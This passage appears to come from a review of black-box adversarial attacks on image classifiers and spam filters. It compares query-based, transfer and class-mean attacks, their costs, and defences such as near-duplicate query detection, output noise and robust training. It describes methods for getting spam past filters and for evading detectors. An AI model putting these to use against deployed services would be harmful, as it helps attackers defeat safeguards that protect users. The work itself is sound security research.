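| ImageNet | 3.4% | AutoZOOM | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | 3.4% | NES | 18,797 | 14,430 |

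(The paper gives a limit of 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, which can't be right if NES succeeded on every image with an average of 18,797.)

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, part of the reduction in queries comes from examples that transfer immediately and so need only one query each. Examples that fail to transfer also help, by giving the search a better starting point. Among the MNIST images that needed a search, this cut AutoZOOM's average from 3,248 queries to 770. On ImageNet, almost no examples transferred immediately, so nearly all of the reduction came from better starting points. The reduction was smaller there, at 23% for NES and 32% for AutoZOOM.

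Surrogates work best when they are trained the same way as the target. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack, ordinary surrogates reduced AutoZOOM's queries by only 3.8%, while two surrogates also trained to resist attack reduced them by 20.5%. Against an ordinary network, the robust surrogates reduced queries by 35.7% and the ordinary ones by 77.1%. None of the 31 combinations of five surrogates transferred well to both kinds of target, so the attacker has to know or guess which kind the target is.

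Suya and colleagues also tried retraining the local models on the labels collected during the search, but found that this didn't help in general, while the better starting points did. An attacker who doesn't care which images the attack succeeds on can save more queries by attacking the easiest ones first. Getting 10 adversarial examples from a pool of 100 ImageNet images took over 70% fewer queries with their ranking of the images than in random order.

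## Measured comparisons of attacks with and without queries

Papers that introduce an attack mostly compare it with attacks of the same kind. Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues (2021) reviewed 20 black-box attacks in *Back in Black* and criticised such papers for often leaving out other leading methods. Some of the 20 are also hard to compare directly with the rest, because they recolour the image or replace part of it instead of keeping to an L2 or L∞ budget. To measure how much queries help, researchers have to run attacks with and without them against the same target. An early experiment that did this used spam filters.

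### Good words for spam

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who adds words typical of legitimate email to get a message past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and tested them on 10,000 later messages to other users. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used *maximum entropy*, better known as logistic regression. Both methods give each word a weight, but maximum entropy fits all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate email. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate email, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam.

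Both filters add up the weights of a message's words and compare the total with a threshold. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through, and the size of the attack is the number of words added.

They tried three ways of choosing words without queries:

- The spammer adds random dictionary words.
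- The spammer adds the most frequent words of ordinary English.
- The spammer ranks words by *frequency ratio*, which is how much more often a word occurs in ordinary English than in spam, and adds the top ones.

Spam is easy to collect, and Lowd and Meek took theirs from a public archive. They assumed that a spammer can't easily get other people's legitimate email, so they used four collections of English instead: Reuters news from 1987, written British English, spoken British English and Usenet posts from 1992.

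A spammer who can query the filter sends test messages and sees only whether the filter blocks them. Both query algorithms start from one blocked and one accepted message. The spammer changes one word at a time until two messages differ by a single word but get different labels, which usually puts both close to the threshold. In First-N, the spammer then tests each dictionary word by adding it to the barely blocked message, and keeps the "good words" that get it through. In Best-N, the spammer looks for the strongest good words by adding a good word together with a spam-like word. If the message still gets through, the good word outweighs the spam-like one.

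The table gives the number of added words that would get the median blocked spam through.

| Choice of words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent words, Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 0 |
| Frequent words, written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 0 |
| Frequent words, spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 0 |
| Frequent words, Usenet | 898 | 845 | 0 |
| Frequency ratio, Reuters | 112 | 735 | 0 |
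| Frequency ratio, written English | 133 | 305 | 0 |
| Frequency ratio, spoken English | 159 | 256 | 0 |
| Frequency ratio, Usenet | 257 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because much of the spam in the training data already contained random words. Ranking words by frequency ratio instead of plain frequency cut the number needed by a factor of between 2 and 14. (These counts are extrapolations from the typical weight of a listed word. The Usenet figure of 898 is more than the 865 words on that list.)

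Lowd and Meek compare their query attacks with the best attack without queries, which needs 112 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. But the best word collection for one filter was the worst for the other, and a spammer who can't query can't find out which filter is in use. To be safe against both, such a spammer would choose spoken English or Usenet and plan on about 256 words.

Which filter was easier to fool also depended on whether the attacker could use queries. Naive Bayes was usually easier without them, probably because it computes its weights from frequency ratios. Maximum entropy was much easier with them, because it puts more weight on a few words, which an attacker can evidently find with queries but not very well from frequencies. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 in naive Bayes, so adding that word could move the median spam nearly two thirds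 of the way to the threshold.

The query counts here aren't directly comparable to those in the image experiments. A spammer needs queries only once, to build the word list, and can then use the list on every message, whereas most image attacks need new queries for each image. If the spammer sends 10 million messages, 62,000 queries come to less than one per hundred messages.

Lowd and Meek also tested retraining. They added up to 100 random words from a 1,000-word list to each spam message, stopping when it got through. With First-N words, naive Bayes blocked 63% less spam than before, and with Best-N words 87% less. Maximum entropy blocked over 99% less in both cases. After retraining on such messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. They tried this only with words found by queries, so they didn't measure how long a list made from public word counts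 would stay useful.

### Digits and small photographs

Bhagoji and colleagues tested random noise, the difference of means, transfer and gradient estimation on the same image networks. The next table covers Model A, an MNIST network, at an L∞ budget of 0.3, and ResNet-32, a CIFAR-10 network, at a budget of 8. The surrogates for transfer were Model B, another MNIST network, and a wider CIFAR-10 ResNet. Each cell gives the success rate, with the mean L2 change in brackets. Where they tried two loss functions, the table shows the result for the one that succeeded more often. A dash means they give no exact figure.

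| Attack | Queries, MNIST / CIFAR-10 | MNIST untargeted | MNIST targeted | CIFAR-10 untargeted | CIFAR-10 targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0 | 8.5% (6.1) | – | 19.4% (439) | – |
| Difference of means | 0 | 44.8% (5.6) | 15.0% (5.6) | 9.3% (441) | 1.2% (440) |
| Transfer, one step | 0 | 80.8% (6.3) | 18.3% (6.3) | 76.6% (439) | 15.8% (439) |
| Transfer, many steps | 0 | 89.8% (4.8) | 54.5% (4.6) | 99.0% (275) | 80.3% (243) |
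| Groups of eight features, one step | 196 / about 800 | 61.5% (6.0) | 15.9% (5.9) | 66.8% (403) | – |
| Principal components, one step | 200 / 800 | 88.1% (6.0) | – | 66.9% (411) | – |
| Full gradient estimate, one step | 1,568 / 6,144 | 92.9% (6.1) | 30.0% (6.0) | 86.0% (410) | 23.8% (440) |
| Groups of eight features, many steps | about 8,000 | 98.4% (1.9) | 73.8% (2.5) | 99.0% (81) | – |
| Principal components, many steps | about 8,000 | 99.9% (2.5) | – | 98.0% (141) | – |
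| Full gradient estimate, many steps | 62,720 / 61,440 | 100% (2.1) | 100% (4.2) | 100% (66) | 100% (90) |

For untargeted attacks, queries added little when the surrogate was good. On CIFAR-10, the success rates were 99.0% for transfer and 100% for gradient estimation, but the second figure comes from only 100 images, so the two are too close to show which attack is better. Using two surrogates instead of one raised the transfer rate to the MNIST network from 89.8% to 97.1%. Queries mattered more for targeted attacks, where transfer reached at most 76.7% on MNIST, even with two surrogates. Queries also made much smaller image changes possible. On CIFAR-10, the L2 change made by the many-step attack with a full gradient estimate was about a quarter of that in the transferred examples.

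Attacks that query the model can do worse than attacks that don't. Bhagoji and colleagues also tried particle swarm optimisation on the MNIST network. It succeeded on 84.1% of digits after 10,000 queries, a lower success rate than that of the transferred examples. Simultaneous perturbation, with one random direction per step, reached 96.7% with 8,000 queries.

In the supplement to the later version of their paper, Bhagoji and colleagues add ZOO to the comparison. ZOO succeeded on every digit in both targeted and untargeted attacks, with a mean change of only 1.5 in the untargeted ones, but it took about 770,000 queries. They claim to use 192 times fewer queries, but the 8,000 listed in their table is only about 96 times fewer, and their attack that used fewer queries reached only 73.8% success when targeted.

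Data statistics helped attacks on MNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, whether the attacks used principal components or the difference of means. In one-step attacks on MNIST, principal components beat random groups by 27 percentage points with the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, the two did equally well in one-step attacks, and random groups made smaller changes in many-step attacks. The difference of means succeeded about five times as often as noise on MNIST, but half as often as noise on CIFAR-10.

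Even the 9.3% success rate overstates the effect of the difference of means, because Bhagoji and colleagues include the 7.6% of clean test images that ResNet-32 already mislabels. The attack therefore added under 2 points, while noise added about 12. In the targeted case, unmodified images would receive a randomly chosen wrong label about 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the difference of means.

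### The same attack on other networks

The two networks in that table are not typical of those Bhagoji and colleagues attacked. The transfer column below gives the best untargeted result from a single surrogate.

| Network | Wrong before the attack | Random noise | Difference of means | Best transfer | Full gradient estimate, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 0.8% | 8.5% | 44.8% | 89.8% | 92.9% |
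| MNIST, Model B | under 1% | 7.8% | 81.5% | surrogate itself | 98.9% |
| MNIST, Model C | under 1% | 4.1% | 20.2% | 79.5% | 86.1% |
| MNIST, Model D | 2.8% | 38.5% | 97.1% | 87.6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 7.6% | 19.4% | 9.3% | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 5.6% | 17.1% | 6.7% | surrogate itself | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10, simple network | 18.6% | 22.2% | 20.3% | 37.7% | 98.9% |

The same shift applied to the same MNIST digits succeeds on 20% to 97% of them, depending on the target network, even though all the networks are accurate. Against Model D, the attack that uses the average image of each of the ten digits succeeded more often than the attack that uses a trained surrogate network, Model B. This was also true for targeted attacks, where the success rates were 59.8% and 36.4%. Model D has no convolutional layers, whereas Model B is almost entirely convolutional. But Model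 B was the second easiest target for the attack that uses average digits, so these results don't show that convolutional layers protect against it.

Transfer rates vary just as widely. Adversarial examples made on the wide ResNet fooled another ResNet 99.0% of the time, but they fooled at most 37.7% of the time on the simple network, which was also the least accurate of the three. Adding surrogates doesn't reliably improve transfer. When Bhagoji and colleagues added Model D to a pair of surrogates for attacking Model A, success fell from 95.0% to 73.5% with one loss function and from 97.1% to 94.4% with the other, and an attacker without queries would not have known to leave Model D out.

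Many-step gradient estimation is the exception, as it succeeded on every attacked image for all seven networks. The main benefit of queries in these experiments is therefore that success does not depend on the choice of target.

### Why noise can beat class means

Bhagoji and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-10 result to poor alignment between the boundaries and the class means. In the two-feature example, noise outperforms the attack based on class means for the same reason, even though the attacker knows the means exactly.

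At the centre of class A, with a budget of 0.4, only the signs (+, −) flip the label. The difference of means gives (+, +), so it fails, while an attacker who picks the signs at random succeeds one time in four.

The comparison also holds for the whole class, whose scores vary around −3.68 with a standard deviation of 2.71.

| Attack at budget 0.4 | Share of class A labelled B |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.7% |
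| Difference of means | 13.0% |
| Random signs | 18.4% |
| Signs corrected for covariance | 54.6% |

On average, random signs don't change the score, but a single draw can change it a lot. Because a near miss still counts as a failure, an attack that always helps a little can lose to one that often hurts but sometimes helps a lot.

An example with two features exaggerates how well noise works, since a quarter of all sign patterns are the best one. In d = 3,072 dimensions, almost no pattern is the best one, and a random pattern typically moves the image only about ε along the gradient. A fixed pattern whose cosine with the gradient is c moves it by ε√d · c, or about 55εc. If the gradient stayed constant, the difference of class means would need a cosine of only 0.018 to move the image as far as typical noise does, and it would always move it in the right direction. So for most CIFAR-10 images,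 either the difference of means must be very nearly at right angles to the gradient, or the networks' response to it must be far from linear. It's hard to tell which without measuring the angle.

### Networks trained to resist attack

Bhagoji and colleagues repeated the untargeted comparison on networks trained partly on adversarial examples. They made these examples in one step using the network itself, in one step using both that network and others, or in many steps.

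| Network and training examples | Wrong before the attack | Random noise | Difference of means | Best transfer | Full gradient estimate, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one step | 0.6% | 1.3% | 6.5% | 16.5% | 76.5% |
| MNIST, several networks | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, many steps | 0.7% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, one step | 7.9% | 10.9% | 9.6% | 30.2% | 100% |
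| CIFAR-10, several networks | 8.3% | 10.4% | 10.1% | 15.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, many steps | 20.9% | 21.4% | 22.9% | 23.2% | 55.0% |

Training on one-step examples stopped most attacks without queries but did little against many-step attacks with queries. Such a network would have looked fairly safe if tested only with transferred examples. Training on many-step examples worked against both kinds of attack, and on MNIST query attacks then beat transfer attacks by only 3 points. The gap may be small partly because the query attack used gradient estimation, which has the same weaknesses as the white-box attack it imitates. Square Attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, later did far better than white-box attacks on a robust MNIST network under an L2 budget.

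An attack that queries the model can do worse than one that doesn't. On the MNIST network trained with one-step adversarial examples, a one-step attack that used 1,568 queries to estimate the gradient succeeded on 2.8% of digits, while the class-means attack, which makes no queries, succeeded on 6.5%. The gradient estimate was accurate, but the gradient near the original digit pointed in a direction that didn't help the attack. When the same attack started with a small random step away from the digit, it succeeded on 32.2%.

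In theory, the difference of means should be a better attack direction against robust classifiers than against ordinary ones. The last row weakly supports this, because its network is the only CIFAR-10 network on which class means did better than noise. But the gap is 1.5 points on 1,000 images and could easily be chance. On MNIST, robust training cut the success of class means from 44.8% to 6.5% or less, so a better direction helps little if the boundary has moved further away.

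### Scores that attackers failed to use

Suya and colleagues ran experiments for their survey on 100 ImageNet photographs that every target network labelled correctly. They usually limited the L∞ norm of the perturbation to 16/255, or about 0.063.

Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks on a service that returns only the top label and its score. The existing attack for this setting was the top-k version of NES, which starts from an image of the target class. They adapted Square Attack to start in the same way, and it clearly beat NES as the number of queries rose towards the limit of 100,000. However, the adapted attack mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label.

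An attacker can always throw the score away, so the best possible attack with a score is at least as good as the best possible attack without one. The result therefore shows how little work researchers had put into the top-k setting. The potential gain is large. At 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues put the best label-only attack at 20% success and attacks with all the scores at nearly 100%. (They also mention a success rate of over 30% for their adapted attack but don't say after how many queries, so it isn't clear how this compares with the 20%.)

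### Giving the older attack the same resources

Another experiment, by Suya and colleagues, reversed the published ranking of ODS-RGF and Square Attack. ODS-RGF is a score-based attack that takes its search directions from surrogate models, while Square Attack uses no surrogates. ODS-RGF's inventors had found that it needed about half as many queries as Square Attack. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. The attacker first sends an example made on the surrogates, and runs Square Attack only if that example fails.

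| Attack | Surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | none | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | four | 100% | 117 |

The combined attack needed about a twentieth of the queries of plain Square Attack. If the images left over for the search were as hard as the average image, about 95% of the examples must have transferred immediately. Suya and colleagues don't report the share, but the leftover images were probably harder than average, which would mean that even more transferred. So most of the reduction in queries came from the transfer attack, which doesn't need queries.

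Some of the success that papers credit to queries also comes from the random starting pattern. In an untargeted test on Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on about 35% of the photographs with its first query, before it had received any information from the network. If its success rate after 100 queries were 90%, the attacker could have achieved about 35 of those percentage points without querying. This baseline depends on the pattern. Square Attack starts with stripes, whereas Bhagoji and colleagues drew noise separately for each pixel. Per-pixel noise is weaker, so using it as the baseline makes queries look more valuable.

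The ranking of attacks changes again when computing time is the main limit. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on Inception-v3: RayS and an attack using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new query with a statistical model of all earlier answers. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often at low query counts, but it needed so much local computation that RayS succeeded much more often when both ran for the same time.

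### Transfer with more patience

Researchers usually stop a targeted transfer attack after a fixed number of steps, such as 40. Suya and colleagues used four surrogates to run several such attacks for longer against a DenseNet-201. The success rate of one attack rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and that of the strongest from about 75% to about 85%.

These figures are far above the 3.4% that *Hybrid Batch Attacks* reported for targeted transfer on ImageNet in 2019. Attack methods had improved since then, but the task was also easier in at least two ways: the budget was 0.063 instead of 0.05, and one of the surrogates was a DenseNet-121, a smaller relative of the target. The earlier experiment also aimed for the target's least likely label. Still, 80% without queries is well above the 20% that Suya and colleagues give for label-only attacks after 10,000 queries, so an attacker with the right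 surrogates can evidently do better than one with only queries.

An attacker who can't query the target has trouble knowing when to stop. The examples fooled all the surrogates almost immediately, long before they worked well on the target. Against a robustly trained Inception-v3, success peaked after about ten steps, but the loss on the surrogates kept rising as if the attack were still improving. Suya and colleagues found no local measurement that reliably indicated when to stop.

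Most of these differences are hard to see in untargeted attacks on ordinary networks, because nearly all the transfer attacks succeed there. When Suya and colleagues halved the perturbation budget to 8/255, the success rates of some attacks fell below 60%. Against a robust network, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. They recommend testing in these harder settings, where a ranking of attacks is useful to an attacker.

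### Untested combinations

Bhagoji and colleagues tested only the plain difference of means, without a covariance correction. In the two-feature example, the correction raises success from 13% to 55%, but the target there is the best linear classifier, for which the corrected direction is exactly right. These experiments don't show how much of that gain would carry over to a ResNet. CIFAR-10 has enough training images to try the correction, and the fair comparison would be with transfer from a linear model trained on the same data.

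The spam experiment comes closest to such a test, but both its filters were linear. Frequency ratios, which make a similar correction for words, worked much better than plain frequencies.

Lowd and Meek's is the only one of these experiments in which the attacker's statistics came from clearly different data. They used news from 1987 to attack filters trained on email from 2004, and the attack still worked. Nobody in these studies computed class means from other photographs of the same ten classes.

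For untargeted attacks, Bhagoji and colleagues always push towards the class with the nearest mean. That is sensible for an L2 attack, but the L∞ attack uses only the signs of the differences between means, which are least reliable where two means nearly coincide, so another of the nine classes might work better. They also report no test of whether people still read the shifted digits correctly. The mean change was 5.6, and Tramèr and colleagues saw faint traces of the other digit at 4, so the 44.8% may include some digits that had become ambiguous.

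Suya and colleagues did not test class means in their ImageNet experiments. None of these studies uses class means to start a query attack, although adversarial examples made on a surrogate model are good starting points even when they fail to fool the target. On MNIST, a class-mean shift alone fools Model D on 97% of digits, so adding queries could raise the success rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

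## What queries cost and how defenders respond

Whether a higher success rate justifies thousands of queries depends on the fee, the time they take and the chance that the service notices. Papers usually report only the number of queries.

### Money, time and accounts

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) estimated the cost of attacks using the terms of a commercial image-labelling service, which at the time charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and limited each user to 1,800 queries a minute. They ran two targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network that returned only labels, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries, which would cost $22 and take about eight minutes at the maximum rate. A label-only version of NES averaged 325,200 queries, which would cost $488 and take about three hours.

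Being noticed can cost far more. If the service closes an account each time it detects an attack, the total cost is

pQ + aD

where p is the price per query, Q the number of queries, a the cost of opening a new account and D the number of detections. A new account may require a phone number or a valid payment card. With the detector of Chen and colleagues running, the Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections. If an account costs $1 (an assumed figure), the attack costs $22 in queries and $288 in accounts. The closed accounts cost more than the queries even at 8 cents each.

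Avoiding detection also adds expense or delay. The attack that Chen and colleagues considered most effective against their detector triggered 97 detections. They estimate that completing it undetected would cost about $1,500 if the service stores each user's last 10,000 queries, and would take over a year if the service stores every query for 100 hours.

### Counting fairly

Most papers average the queries over successful attacks only. Let s be the success rate, q the mean number of queries in a successful attack, and L the limit at which the attacker gives up. If every failed attempt runs to the limit, the mean number of queries per success is

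q + L(1 − s)/s

Against a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network, the best NES attack of Chen and colleagues succeeded on 17% of images, with a mean of 22,510 queries per success and a limit of 200,000 per image. Including the queries spent on failed attempts, each success takes about a million queries. At the 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, that costs about $1,500, compared with $34 when only successful attempts are counted.

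An attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's answers has to query the target before attacking any images. Labelling 50,000 images this way would cost $75. Those 50,000 queries average 5,000 per attacked image if the attacker goes on to attack ten images, but only half a query per image if the attacker goes on to attack 100,000. A paper that counts only queries made during the attack itself would report zero in both cases.

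The attacker can also use queries to make one universal perturbation for all images. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) does this by querying many different images once or twice each. In the one-query version, the attacker draws several small patterns at random, repeats each across the whole image, and adds each to its own batch of fresh images. The average loss on each batch measures how well its pattern works, and an evolution strategy uses these results to draw the next patterns.

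The images in a batch differ, so some of the differences in loss come from the images and not from the patterns. In the two-query version, the attacker changes the current perturbation in opposite directions and queries the model with each image under both resulting perturbations. Subtracting one loss from the other removes much of the image's own effect. On MNIST, 1,000 queries gave a success rate of 49.9% with one query per image and 88.7% with two. Both versions use the model's scores, and untargeted attacks also need the images' true labels.

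On ImageNet, Willmott and colleagues used 40,000 images for queries and tested the perturbation on 10,000 others, with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The one-query version fooled four networks on 61% to 72% of correctly labelled images, but Inception-v3 on only 22%. The two-query version fooled those four on 64% to 77% and Inception-v3 on 46%.

For the ResNet-50, the universal, one-query perturbation took 40,000 queries to create, which cost $60, and succeeded on 67.5% of images. Square Attack averaged 73 queries per image on the same architecture and budget, and nearly always succeeded. The universal perturbation therefore needs fewer queries per success only if the attacker uses it on more than about 810 images.

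Targeted universal perturbations cost much more. With two queries per image, they took 4 million queries, or $6,000, and reached 44% to 52% on the ResNet-50. The abstract gives a figure of over 66%, which matches the paper's MNIST result. The one-query version took 40 million queries, or $60,000, and reached 21% for the one target class tested. The paper mentions only about 14 million extra images for these attacks, so it's hard to see how the one-query version could have queried each image just once. Willmott and colleagues call these query counts impractical.

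### Looking for near-duplicates

Most query attacks send many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. Chen and colleagues' detector keeps a history of each account's queries and looks for this pattern. A small network, the *encoder*, turns each image into 256 numbers. The detector compares these numbers rather than the pixels, because shifting a picture slightly can change many pixel values while leaving it looking the same.

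Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of similar images, with codes eᵢ and eₚ, and pairs of different images, with codes eⱼ and eₙ. It minimises

‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²)

The first term pulls the codes of similar images together, and the second pushes the codes of different images at least m apart. For each new query, the detector computes the mean distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and raises an alarm if the mean is below a threshold.

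The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can raise an alarm, and it clears its history after each alarm, so it can detect an attack at most once every 51 queries. Dividing the query counts of the two unmodified attacks by 51 gives almost exactly the 288 and 6,377 detections that Chen and colleagues report, so the detector caught these attacks at nearly every opportunity. But an attack that finishes within 50 queries, as Square Attack often does when the model returns scores, would escape detection.

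Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, assume that attackers can easily open new accounts. Their system compares queries across all accounts and rejects suspicious ones instead of banning anyone. It makes a *fingerprint* of each image as follows:

1. The system rounds pixel values to coarse levels, which removes very small changes.
2. It lays the values out in a line and takes every run of 20 or 50 neighbouring values, depending on the dataset. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 runs of 20.
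3. It converts each run into a number with a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The hash includes a secret random value, so an outsider can't predict the result.
4. It sorts the numbers and keeps 50 from one end of the list as the fingerprint.

The system rejects a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any stored fingerprint. Small changes to an image leave most runs intact, so most of the fingerprint stays the same.

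Li and colleagues tested five targeted attacks. ECO, a score-based attack, searches over combinations of changes without estimating a gradient. The table gives the share of queries that Blacklight flagged, the mean number of queries before the first flag, and the median number needed to complete the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: flagged / first flag / median queries | ImageNet: flagged / first flag / median queries |
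|---|---|---|
| NES with scores | 98.4% / 2 / 1,961 | 97.6% / 3 / 10,213 |
| NES with labels only | 98.4% / 2 / 6,447 | 95.2% / 6 / over 100,000 |
| ECO | 99.6% / 2 / 760 | 99.9% / 2 / 3,066 |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% / 28 / 2,076 | 94.9% / 48 / 69,509 |
| HopSkipJump | 96.4% / 6 / 957 | 98.3% / 7 / 12,625 |

When Blacklight rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10 still got answers to 31.2% of its queries, so if all queries were equally useful, it should have needed only about three times as many as without the defense, or about 6,700. The rejected queries were probably the most useful ones, since an attacker has to send very similar images to make the final small improvements.

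Li and colleagues also ran the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged under 2% of queries, and attackers who kept querying succeeded in 78% to 100% of cases. But the detector was working about as designed, since one detection per 51 queries is just under 2%. It protects a model by forcing attackers to pay for new accounts, and this test treated new accounts as free.

Li and colleagues also tested Blacklight on recorded attacks thinned to ten queries each. It detected 91% to 100% of those based on HopSkipJump, ECO and score-based NES, but only 48% for the Boundary Attack and 31% for label-only NES. The thinned sequences weren't working attacks, so they only approximate what an efficient attacker would send.

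Attackers have made such detectors less effective by adapting their attacks, so detection rates for unmodified attacks are optimistic. Blacklight remained effective against adapted attacks in its inventors' own tests. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* proposed a newer detector in 2026.

### What detection costs ordinary users

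Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if one user sent them all in random order. That is about 50 alarms in 50,000 queries, and each could lead to an innocent user's account being closed. They acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate. Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1%, and each false alarm rejects only one image.

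We can't infer much from either figure about users who send near-duplicates for innocent reasons, such as video frames or several shots of the same scene. Blacklight also compares queries across accounts, so if two people upload the same popular picture, the fingerprints are identical and the system rejects the later upload. A service could answer an exact copy with its stored result, but Li and colleagues don't test this.

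These defenses need little storage or computation. Chen and colleagues estimate that storage costs at most $0.14 per user per month, even for a user who constantly queries at the maximum rate. Blacklight needs about 2 gigabytes to store a million fingerprints and a few milliseconds to check a query against 100,000 of them. It also has to keep hashes of every user's images for about a day, though the hashes don't directly reveal the images.

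### Noise and missing scores

A defender can also make each answer less useful to an attacker. Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every score. Even slight noise can hide the small score differences that attackers use to estimate gradients.

On their CIFAR-10 network, a class's probability differed by an average of only 0.0002 between two probes. If σ = 0.01, the difference between two noisy scores has an error of 0.014, about 70 times as large. The attacker then gets the sign of the slope right about 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. If ΔF is the true difference, the ratio of signal to noise, in squared units, is about

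(ΔF)² / 2σ²

Here it is 0.0002, so the attacker would need to repeat each pair of queries about 5,000 times to bring the average error down to the size of the signal. Aithal and Li model the whole attack and also find that it needs about 5,000 times as many queries, and around 10¹⁰ times as many for Inception-v3.

The derivation of these factors does not justify their precision. It assumes that the noise is small compared with the probability, but on Inception-v3 the classes below the top one have an average probability of 0.0003. Noise of 0.01 would make nearly half of those returned probabilities negative. The calculation also uses a probe of 0.00001, a hundredth of the size in the original NES attack, and noise affects larger probes less.

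Accuracy hardly fell for σ up to 0.02, because this much noise changes the label only when the top two scores are close. The noise would do more harm to users who need the smaller scores. For example, a user checking whether a rare diagnosis has a probability of 0.1% or 1% would get mostly noise.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add noise to the input instead. They find that the defence's effectiveness depends on the size of the noise relative to the attacker's probe. When both were 0.01, NES almost never failed. But an attacker can't keep enlarging the probe to overcome the noise, because raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

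More noise protects better but lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so Qin and colleagues also fine-tune the classifier on noisy images to help it tolerate the noise. When they added noise to a network already trained to resist attack, its accuracy under Square Attack rose by up to 23.1%. Two papers from 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, propose other defences against attacks that use the model's scores.

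The simplest defense is to return only the label. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, this more than tripled the median number of queries NES needed on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries. But HopSkipJump, which was designed for labels, needed a median of only 957 queries on CIFAR-10. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because HopSkipJump had an L2 budget and NES an L∞ budget. Returning only the label also means that ordinary users can't see the scores, which indicate when the classifier is unsure.

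### Defending against attacks without queries

Checking for near-duplicate queries and adding noise don't help against an attacker who sends only the final image. That image has no near-duplicates in the query history, and the attacker didn't use the model's scores to make it, so noise in the scores doesn't matter. Input noise does affect the image, but the defender keeps it small enough to leave most predictions unchanged, including wrong ones.

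The defender therefore has to make the classifier itself harder to fool. Chen and colleagues combined their detector with *ensemble adversarial training*, which trains a network on adversarial examples made against several other networks. They then tested whether adversarial examples made against a separate surrogate also fooled the CIFAR-10 network, with L∞ perturbations of at most 0.05.

| Network | Errors on clean images | One-step transfer, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner transfer, untargeted | Carlini–Wagner transfer, targeted |
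|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 73.8% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Robustly trained | 14.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 1.0% |

After robust training, the untargeted examples caused about as many errors as clean images did. But the attacker in this test had only one surrogate model, and the training nearly doubled errors on clean images. The Boundary Attack, which queries the model, still succeeded on 95% of images, although it triggered an average of 391 detections. Robust training therefore complements the detector, which flags query attacks but misses examples made with a surrogate.

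Bhagoji and colleagues found the same division on CIFAR-10, where only training on many-step adversarial examples gave much protection against query attacks. Even then, gradient estimation raised the error rate about 34 percentage points above the rate on clean images, compared with about 2 points for the best attack without queries. The training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.4% to 79.1%.

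Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. The best transfer attack fooled the ordinary network on 99.0% of images and the robust, many-step-trained network on 23.2%. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 15% of its inputs are such attacks. A defender may accept the trade at a much lower rate if errors caused by attacks do more harm than ordinary ones. On MNIST there was no such trade, because robust training didn't reduce clean accuracy.

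Robust training can also make query-saving methods less effective. On MNIST, training on one-step adversarial examples cut the success rate of the many-step attack with 100 principal components from 99.9% to 50.7%, below the 76.5% for the attack using the full gradient estimate. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding training made almost no difference, and the attack with 400 components still succeeded on 97% of images.

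Defenders can also try to keep the data private, because data-statistics attacks and most surrogate models depend on it. This may help with medical scans or a bank's fraud records, which outsiders can't easily collect, but it does little for digits or everyday photographs. Even for email, which is mostly private, Lowd and Meek's spammer got useful word lists from old news stories and Usenet posts.
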